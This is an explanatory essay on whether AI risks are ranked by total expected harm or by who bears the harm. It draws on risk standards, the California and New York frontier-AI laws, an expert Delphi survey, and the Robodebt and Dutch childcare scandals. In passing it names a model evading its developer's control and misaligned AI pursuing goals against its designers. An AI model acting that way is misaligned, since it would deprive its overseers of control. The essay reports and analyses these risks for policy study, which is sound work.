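# Ranking AI risks by total expected harm or by who bears the harm

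## Totals and distributions: the question and a worked example

An AI hiring program may turn away qualified applicants, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, and a more capable AI system might one day help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Governments, companies, charities and researchers cannot work on all of these risks at once, so they rank them. One common method is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, add up the results over everyone affected, and deal with the largest total first. Scholars of fairness and justice object that a total does not show who is harmed. They want a ranking to reflect whether a harm falls on a few people or on many, and above all whether it falls on people who are already badly off.

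Guidance on risk management mostly ranks risks by total expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, without mentioning who suffers the harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) instead proposes scoring each category of harm by how concentrated it is and flagging the highest-scoring categories for regulators.

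Groups of researchers also divide loosely along these lines. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes "alignment" research, which tries to keep powerful AI systems in line with human interests, as having a mainly utilitarian agenda. Utilitarians hold that the best option is the one with the greatest total well-being, counting each person equally. The paper finds prioritarian or egalitarian values in the agenda of AI ethics. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and egalitarians hold that inequality between people is itself objectionable. Many people fit neither description, as the paper stresses.

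### What a ranking decides

The trade-off is clearest with money, because a grant that pays for an audit of a welfare algorithm cannot also pay for a test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. This is true even when budgets are large. The MacArthur Foundation announced that ten American foundations would spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, on work in areas such as labour, education and democracy (*Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*, 2025). Among donors to AI safety, the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as planning to give $20–40 million and Macroscopic Ventures $100 million in a year.

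Research time is limited in the same way, and the two research communities quarrel over who gets too much of it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers, defined narrowly as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers (6.0%). Most of the safety papers dealt with the inner workings of models, attacks on them or training them to behave, rather than with disasters. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

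Legislators and regulators also have to decide which AI risks to address first. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for many "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those rules now apply from December 2027, while the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, has applied since August 2025, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed the rules for practical reasons, because technical standards were late and national authorities still had to be set up. Nobody presented the delay as a judgement about whose harm matters, but it makes job applicants and borrowers wait longer for protection.

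### The basic terms

A *harm* is a loss to someone, such as death, injury, or the loss of income, liberty or standing. A *risk* is a possible harm together with its probability. Harms of different kinds are hard to put on one scale. Saeri and colleagues had to treat more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, and civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms as equally severe, and they concede that these levels may not be equivalent.

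*Expected harm* is the harm in each possible outcome times the probability of that outcome, added over all outcomes and all people. If P(s) is the probability of outcome s, and hᵢ(s) is the harm that person i suffers in it, then

expected harm = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ hᵢ(s).

A 1% chance of 500 deaths therefore comes to 5 expected deaths. The inner sum, over people, is an example of *aggregation*, which means adding different people's gains and losses into one total. That total can outweigh any single person's loss.

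The *distribution* of a harm is who bears the harm or its risk, and how much. Harm is *concentrated* when a small or identifiable group bears a large share per person.

A *correlated* risk tends to strike many people together or not at all. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of buildings in an earthquake zone, where a shared epicentre and similar soil can bring down several at once. If three buildings each have a one-in-three chance of collapse, the expected number of collapses is one, however the buildings are related. But the chance of losing all three is 1 in 27 if they fail independently and 1 in 3 if they stand or fall together.

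One can judge a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how people fare in each possible outcome. If a doctor tosses a fair coin to decide which of two patients gets the only dose of a drug, the patients are equal ex ante and very unequal ex post. Total expected harm is the same from either standpoint, because one can add up everyone's harm in each outcome and then average over outcomes, or average each person's harm first and then add up the people, and get the same figure. Anyone who cares about distribution has to choose between the standpoints, because an option can look fair from one and unfair from the other.

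### Four contrasts that people run together

Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that smarter machines replacing humans is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. He is comparing an uncertain future catastrophe that would affect everyone with present, documented harms that are smaller in scale and fall more heavily on some groups. Two people could agree with Hinton for quite different reasons.

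Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found the same bundling in the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Researchers used them to describe how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain the effects are and how extreme they are. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat whether to help the worst off first as a further, moral question, and someone's answer to it need not follow from their answers to the others. Four contrasts matter most for ranking risks: total or distribution, future or present, uncertain or already occurring, and catastrophic or small. The first is about the standard used to rank risks, while the other three describe the harm.

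A concern for distribution can be a reason to work on future catastrophes as well as present harms. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including power centralisation, described in the survey as a concentration of power and resources in a few hands that leaves benefits unfairly shared and society more unequal. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from it by 2030 at 18% if institutions carry on as they are. Someone who cared only about distribution would have good reason to work on preventing that catastrophe. Familiar kinds of disaster also harm people unequally. In an AI-assisted epidemic, people without access to a hospital would presumably die at higher rates than people with access.

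Suppose an error in hospital software now kills 300 patients a year, and a future attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. Ranking by total expected harm puts the software error first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that if researchers ranked projects purely by how much harm they could expect to prevent, work on future catastrophes would get no automatic priority. They suspect it would not rank higher than other work, but they give no calculations. The expert survey gives them some support. False or misleading information, a problem chatbot users already face, came fifth of the 24 risks for expected severity, at 3.44 on a five-point scale against 3.49 for the top risk.

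**Uncertain or already occurring.** This distinction often differs from the one between future and present. Software that controls a power grid tonight may have a 1% chance of causing a blackout before morning, so the risk is present but the harm is uncertain. A lending model that wrongly refuses mortgages today will leave some families with less to pass on in thirty years, which is a future harm but not a very speculative one. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers overlook cases like this, where today's systems entrench an injustice for a very long time.

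Whether a harm counts as catastrophic or small depends on what one measures. A fire-alarm failure that kills all 40 residents of a care home barely changes a national total, while a scam that takes $20 from each of 500 million people costs $10 billion and may ruin nobody. A catastrophe also doesn't have to be sudden or exotic. Even assuming that institutions take pragmatic precautions, the experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030, and inequality and unemployment 11%. I would not rely heavily on those percentages, which reflect one panel's beliefs and depend on a threshold that $100 billion of losses is enough to cross. But they do show that specialists readily call a slow harm, already under way, a potential catastrophe.

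### Three failures with 100 expected deaths each

Real arguments about AI risk mix moral disagreement with disagreement about the facts. Bristow and colleagues think alignment and ethics researchers are at odds partly because they disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is. An invented example can remove that disagreement by fixing the probabilities in advance.

Take a population of 1,000,000 people and three possible AI failures.

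- **Concentrated.** The failure threatens only the 1,000 residents of one poor district. Each has an independent 10% chance of death, meaning that one resident's death makes no other resident's death more or less likely.
- **Spread.** Everyone in the population has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of death.
- **Correlated.** There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies. Otherwise nobody does.

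The arithmetic is short:

- Concentrated: 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 expected deaths.
- Spread: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 expected deaths.
- Correlated: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 + 0.9999 × 0 = 100 expected deaths.

| | Concentrated | Spread | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of death for each | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 | 100 |
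| Likely death toll | about 80 to 120 | about 80 to 120 | 0, or very rarely 1,000,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically nil | practically nil | 99.99% |

The totals match because the expected number of deaths is the sum of everyone's individual chances of death, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. This holds whether or not the deaths are independent, so correlations between them don't affect the total. It also doesn't matter which person has which probability. If the concentrated failure happened in a rich district of the same size instead of the poor one, the expected number of deaths would still be 100.

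Ex ante, the concentrated case differs from the other two. Each resident of the district faces a thousand times the risk that anyone faces in the spread case, and people outside the district face none. The spread and correlated cases give every individual the same risk, 1 in 10,000. Ex post, the concentrated and spread cases both end with roughly 100 deaths, though in the concentrated case all the dead come from the same district. The correlated case never ends with close to 100 deaths. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from the average, is about 10,000 deaths, compared with about 10 for each of the others.

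The risk that particle-collider experiments would destroy the Earth is a real example of the correlated case. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) examines an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the probability. That is comparable to a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Multiplied by the roughly six billion people then alive, it gives 120 expected deaths. The paper also discusses whether expected deaths are a reasonable measure of such a risk.

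The example assumes that death is the only harm, that the million people are alike in age and health, and that nobody outside the population is harmed. It also leaves out people not yet born. The correlated failure would kill a million people but leave the rest of humanity alive, so it is not an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects).

Suppose a regulator can prevent only one of the three failures, at the same cost whichever it is. Ranking by expected deaths produces a three-way tie. Two preferences that economists call risk equity (for more equal probabilities of harm) and catastrophe aversion (for avoiding many deaths at once) would break it. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) examines how the two interact. A regulator who considers only the total has neither preference,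 and so has no reason to prefer one of the three options. If spread carried 101 expected deaths instead of 100, that regulator would choose to prevent spread.

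## How AI risks are ranked by expected harm

The example above gave the probability and death toll of each of the three failures. An agency ranking real AI risks has to estimate those numbers itself, and real risks cause other harms besides deaths. For each risk, its analysts list the possible outcomes, give each one a probability, convert the different harms to one scale, and add them up, weighted by probability. They then put the risk with the largest total first.

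### The calculation, step by step

Suppose a state government plans to use a model to flag benefit fraud, and its analysts list three possible outcomes. In the first, the model works properly. In the second, it has a minor fault, and 1,000 families wrongly lose $2,000 each. In the third, it has a major fault, and the same families lose $20,000 each, police wrongly detain 50 people, and two people die after losing medical coverage.

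Even writing the list takes judgement, because analysts have to measure harm against some alternative. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues described a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert supposed that this might cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths to attribute to the formula.

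Analysts then assign each outcome a probability, say 90% for no fault, 8% for the minor fault and 2% for the major one. They can estimate the chance of a familiar fault from past cases, but for something that has never happened they mostly have to ask experts.

The third step converts detentions and deaths into dollars. If the analysts value a death at $10 million, the order of magnitude US agencies use, and a wrongful detention at $200,000, then the harm from the major fault is $20 million in lost benefits, $10 million in detentions and $20 million in deaths, or $50 million in total. The harm from the minor fault is $2 million. The expected harm is therefore 0.08 × $2 million + 0.02 × $50 million, or $1.16 million.

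In general, let xᵢₖ(s) be the amount of harm of kind k that person i suffers in outcome s, and let wₖ be the value the analysts put on one unit of that kind of harm. Then

expected harm = Σₛ P(s) × Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ × xᵢₖ(s).

This is the formula from the previous section with the conversion written out. The weights wₖ can decide the ranking. For example, a chatbot scam that is certain to take $1 from each of 1.2 million people would have an expected harm of $1.2 million, just above the fraud model. If the analysts had valued a wrongful detention at $500,000, the fraud model would have come to $1.46 million and ranked first, even though nobody had learned anything new about either system.

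Summing harm over people, Σᵢ, removes the information about who is hurt. Before that step, a full spreadsheet has a row for every person, which shows that a thousand families on benefits bear most of the fraud model's expected harm, while the scam costs each victim a dollar. Afterwards there is one number per outcome. If the analysts average over outcomes first, they get a list of each person's expected harm, which is the kind of list used by rules that cap the risk to any individual. Adding up the list then removes the information about who is hurt. Utilitarians defend this step as a way of counting everyone equally.

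In practice, this information is often lost earlier. Analysts seldom have data on each person and instead start from totals such as "two deaths" or "$20 million". Converting harms into money can also hide how badly people are affected. A $20,000 loss is recorded as the same figure for a family on benefits as for a millionaire, though it will do the family far more damage. Utilitarians would object to this too, because they want to add up well-being.

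### The size of a risk and the value of an extra dollar

A large total doesn't show that spending money on the risk will do much good. For that, one needs the harm averted per dollar:

(expected harm without the measure − expected harm with it) ÷ cost of the measure.

Suppose one risk carries 1,000 expected deaths a year, and a $10 million programme would cut it by 0.1%, saving one life. Another carries 100 expected deaths a year, and a programme with the same budget would cut it by 20%, saving 20 lives. A regulator who cares only about total expected harm should fund the second programme, even though it addresses a risk a tenth the size.

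So even a utilitarian needs more than a ranking by size to decide how to spend money. ISO 31000 advises dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, which would give the larger risk about ten times as much money as the smaller one. That may be a reasonable default when nobody knows which risks are easy to reduce, but here it would waste money. The return also changes as spending grows, since organisations tend to pay for the cheap and effective measures first.

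Saeri and colleagues had experts rate every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems, was 16.6% under the first scenario and 7% under the second. For power centralisation, it was 18% and 11%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how hard each risk would be to reduce, and they list this as a limitation.

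The survey results don't show that racing is the easier problem to fix. The survey's description of the mitigations was short by design and included no budget, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. Nobody can work out harm averted per dollar from their answers. Saeri and colleagues add that a risk that starts high has further to fall.

### What the standard definitions include

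The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its 2023 edition describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The EU's AI Act combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Neither text requires anyone to multiply the two, and many organisations instead plot likelihood against impact on a coloured grid.

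The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. A company could therefore apply the standard conscientiously and still give little weight to rejected job applicants, if treating them fairly is not among its objectives and it expects no lawsuits.

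These definitions allow organisations to consider how harm is distributed but don't require it. NIST's framework lists discrimination against a section of the population among the harms to look for. But it assigns no weights to these harms, so an organisation can record that a harm falls on one group and still rank it by its total.

### Legal and company thresholds for catastrophe

Legislators regulating the most powerful AI models have mostly set a threshold of harm rather than asking for estimates of total expected harm. Developers must plan for any risk that could cross the threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must contribute materially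 to the harm.

New York originally set a higher threshold than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, gives New York's outdated figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold as California, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, confirms that the two definitions match. California's threshold was also lowered from 100, the number in an earlier draft of its bill analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly.

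The casualties or losses must also arise from a single incident, a condition that appears in a later California State Assembly analysis as well as in New York's text. And the New York State Senate text recognises only three routes to catastrophe:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
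- it evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed one person a week would kill 52 people in a year, but in separate incidents and by none of the listed routes. The definition also excludes a model that wrongly rejects a million mortgage applicants. New York doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as lost property, so a stock-market crash could cause losses far above $1 billion without qualifying.

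The 50-person line also doesn't measure expected harm. A near-certain incident with 49 deaths falls below it, while a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths might be above it, even though that is only 10 expected deaths. Neither state sets a minimum probability for a "material" risk. If each of the three failures in the worked example came from one incident by a listed route, the line would not distinguish them by who dies. The concentrated and spread failures would both exceed it, with about 100 deaths each. The correlated failure would far exceed it if it happened, but a court or regulator would have to decide whether 1 in 10,000 is a material chance.

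AI companies have set much higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures to illustrate catastrophic risk.

Each of these lines is set at either a number of casualties or a sum of money. Dividing the money by the number of casualties gives a rough price per casualty, which varies enormously between lines.

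| Where the line comes from | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | around $100 million |
| "Catastrophic" in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | more than 1 million killed | $100 billion or more | about $100,000 |

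Anyone who ranks risks by a label that covers both sides treats the two as morally equal, though nobody who drafted these lines has claimed that they are.

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" works without a head count. One death is enough, and so is serious harm to one person's health. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also qualifies, as does serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. (The Act's separate requirements for assessing effects on those rights come up later.)

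The comparison with the American numbers is a little unfair, because the 50-person threshold covers what developers must prepare for, while the EU definition covers what they must report after something has gone wrong. New York's reporting duty is a closer match. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that injures even one person. It also includes the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, if the theft leads to a death or an injury. The EU and New York still differ in the kinds of harm they cover. If a hospital's triage software put a patient last in the queue because of racial bias and the patient died, that would be a serious incident in the EU. It would not be a critical safety incident in New York unless the bias involved one of the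 largest models and a loss of control.

American states regulate AI bias mostly in statutes other than their AI safety laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most state AI laws and proposals, which deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers. Because the laws are separate, legislators don't have to rank the risk of a pathogen against that of a biased hiring tool, but an agency with one budget for both still has to.

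### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues ranked both kinds of harm together. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The 24 risks came from a catalogue that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks.

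Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts varies by risk. Expertise in the lack of transparency of AI systems was claimed by 163 people, in discrimination by 100 and in environmental harm by 34. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm.

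| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | none, or minor injuries | under $10,000 | none, or noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
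| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | systemic oppression at global scale |

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

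Two of the other categories directly concern unequal treatment: unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, and AI that performs worse for some groups than for others. With mitigations, both fall between 5% and 10%, since every risk stayed above 5% and neither was among the five above 10%. The gap between inequality and discrimination is therefore at most about six percentage points, which is small given that the 95% intervals for the five most severe risks under business as usual were 9 to 13 points wide.

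All of the percentages may be too high. People who answer surveys about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the threshold was 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. In its press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), MIT Sloan warns against combining the 24 probabilities into one because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks".

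Ranking risks requires less accuracy than forecasting them, because the order would stay the same if the experts overestimated every risk by a similar factor. But the order also depends on the severity scale.

### What happens when ten kinds of harm share one scale

A risk can do several kinds of harm at once. According to the notes on MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, a chart of the results by the group that ran the study, the experts were told to use the highest severity level that applied, so they did not add the harms together. A technology that severely damaged health, privacy and democratic institutions would score 4, the same as one that caused only a severe financial loss.

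Many everyday harms would probably reach the top level most easily through financial losses. Spread evenly over eight billion people, $100 billion is $12.50 each. One expert on false information cited the cost of scams and doubted that any amount of money could keep the damage below $100 billion in five years. An expert thinking about weapons may have had a million deaths in mind. Both answers go into the same column, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold. The equal 12% figures for environmental harm and for weapons and cyberattacks therefore need not refer to comparable events.

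The implied price of a life also changes between levels. The top of the "substantial" level pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each, while the top of the "severe" level pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for the "catastrophic" level from $10 billion to $100 billion because some present-day damage already exceeded $10 billion. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level.

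For discrimination, the conversion may matter more than the experts' probability estimates. The scale puts "systemic discrimination" at level 2, alongside nonfatal injuries and losses of up to $1 million. Apartheid-like conditions reach level 4. Oppression counts as catastrophic only if it is global, so a country that used AI to impose apartheid on its own minority would not qualify, but a worldwide loss of $12.50 per person would. This could be defensible if the levels are meant to track how many people suffer. But then a harm scores low partly because it is concentrated, so the score can't be used as independent evidence that concentrated harms matter less.

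Experts could get around this by using another column. One expert who rated discrimination estimated that biased decisions in hiring, insurance and lending cost more than $2 billion a year, which counts as a "severe" financial loss. The rating therefore depends on whether an expert thought to estimate the injustice's financial cost.

The ranking is then an average of levels. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the arithmetic with a risk that has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. Multiplying each chance by the number of its level and adding the results gives

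0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

This score differs from expected harm because moving up one level always adds one point, even when the harm itself grows a hundredfold or more. A risk that is certain to be substantial scores 3.0 and kills at most 99 people. A risk with a 60% chance of being negligible and a 40% chance of killing over a million people scores 2.6, so it ranks lower despite having at least 400,000 expected deaths.

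The actual results show a similar but less dramatic pattern. False information is among the five most severe risks by average level, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of their designers or users, is not in the top five, although the experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe, about 17%. More of the points for false information must have come from the middle of the scale.

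The top level has no upper limit, which flattens the ranking further. A 10% chance of 1.1 million deaths and a 10% chance of human extinction each add half a point to the score, even though their expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 7,000. Researchers most worried about extinction therefore have as much reason to object to this scale as those most worried about discrimination.

Any common scale needs some exchange rate between deaths, dollars and rights, and Saeri and colleagues published theirs, so readers can see how it affects the ranking. They also asked each expert which three risks concerned them most, without using a severity scale. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second, at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was 20th by severity. Part of the difference may be that every expert answered this question about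 all 24 risks, including ones outside their expertise. The broad groups in the severity ranking are more reliable than the exact places, since the top five scores are almost level.

### Whose vulnerability the experts rated

A severity score leaves out who is hurt, but experts in the study also rated the vulnerability of seven roles and 14 sectors of the economy, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). Vulnerability here combines exposure (how much people and organisations deal with AI or depend on it) and sensitivity (how badly they would suffer if the risk occurred).

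The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders" as the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically got 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data got 2 for most risks. The sectors they rated as most exposed were information, finance and national security. Health care had a median of 4 for discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance.

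None of the categories is a demographic group, and the experts gave no ratings by race, sex, age, income, disability or country. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the group's own summary, defines affected stakeholders as entities "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs", which includes most of the public. A well-paid professional whose loan application is approved and a cleaner whom the same software wrongly rejects share one category and one rating. Readers also can't tell from the 4 for health care which patients the discrimination would hurt.

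Some experts used the written comments to raise concerns about who would be harmed, because the rating form had no place for these concerns. One wrote that speakers of languages with little training data, and people in countries with poor digital infrastructure, would suffer disproportionately even with safeguards in place. Another asked for an extra category for people subject to an AI decision, such as someone refused a loan, whom the expert considered extremely vulnerable.

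The panel might not have been well placed to rate such groups anyway. Of the roughly 211 experts who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. The severity score also leaves out the vulnerability ratings, whichever groups they cover, so a risk would have ranked the same even if experts had rated the public as barely vulnerable to it.

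## AI harm concentrated on present-day groups

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated "affected stakeholders" as highly vulnerable without naming any group. Court judgments and compensation records are more specific, and sometimes show how many people an automated system hurt, who they were and how much each lost.

Harm is concentrated on a group when the average harm per person in the group is well above the average in the whole population. If the group makes up a share *g* of the population and bears a share *s* of the total harm, the ratio of the two averages is *s* ÷ *g*. In the worked example, the 1,000 residents of the poor district are 0.1% of the population. They bear all of the expected harm in the concentrated case, a ratio of 1,000, and 0.1% of it in the spread case, a ratio of 1.

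The group has to be defined by something like income, nationality or address, rather than by having been harmed. Otherwise every harm would count as concentrated, because its victims bear all of it.

### Five things "concentrated" can mean

People use the word for several facts about a harm, and each can be true without the others.

- **A large loss per person.** A warehouse robot kills one worker, who could have been anyone on the shift.
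- **A high share falling on one group.** A billing error costs 10,000 people $3 each, and 9,000 of them live in the same small town.
- **A group that was already badly off.** A faulty trading program that ruins forty fund managers does not meet this condition. One that ruins forty cleaners does.
- **Repeated harm to the same people.** A face-recognition system makes 300 wrongful stops a year, and 200 of them are of the same ten men.
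- **A gap between those who gain and those who lose.** New dispatch software gets ambulances to most of a city a minute sooner and to one neighbourhood ten minutes later.

The ratio *s* ÷ *g* measures only the share of the harm that falls on a group, so it would be just as high for the $3 billing error if the amount were $30,000. Critics of ranking by totals usually base their moral argument on cases where several of these facts hold at once. The two best-documented cases are welfare scandals.

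### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the victims' latest settlement, explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone who could not explain a difference got a debt.

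Someone who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, has an annual income of A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would assume they had earned A$500 in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and would flag an overpayment. For someone with the same wage every fortnight, the average would match their actual income. The errors therefore fell on people who moved in and out of work, which is common among people who claim benefits.

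None of this needed AI, since the faulty step was a division. The government kept using it despite legal advice and numerous tribunal decisions against it. But automation let the government apply the mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. Beach puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 paid back roughly A$751 million.

Australia had about 25 million people in 2019, so the money recovered comes to A$30 per Australian. The people who paid lost an average of A$1,970, about 66 times as much. Some people were affected much more than that average suggests. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that the woman who led the class action was twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some victims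 went without food or took their own lives, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The scheme was also meant to benefit everyone else. It was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, or A$68 per Australian, but it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. An analyst who had foreseen the deaths, distress and litigation could have rejected Robodebt on its total harm alone. So Robodebt is only partly a case where looking at the total obscured who was harmed, because the total was also badly estimated.

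SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the government's 2020 payout at more than A$1.8 billion. The settlement approved in June 2026 adds A$475 million, and about 125,000 people have registered for it. A person from whom the government took money can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Someone who never paid but can show that the debt harmed them can get A$1,000. Claimants can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. For the first time, people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them can claim if the debt contributed to that death.

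The first payments should go out before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Beach expects the last in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority stopped many parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over very small mistakes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that 11,000 people came under extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, and that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) puts the number of children in the thousands and reports that they still do not know exactly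 why they were removed.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of €40,418, according to the official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). The average measures compensation rather than losses. A parent gets back the benefit they wrongly lost, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. The government raises any total below €30,000 to that amount. Help with debts is separate.

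Even the number of victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Officials had accepted that the tax authority stopped these parents' benefits without writing to them first, although its records showed that it had sent many of them letters. The government calls the report incorrect and incomplete (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). It argues that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent answered, and refuses to reassess everyone. If NRC is right, there were at most about 24,000 victims.

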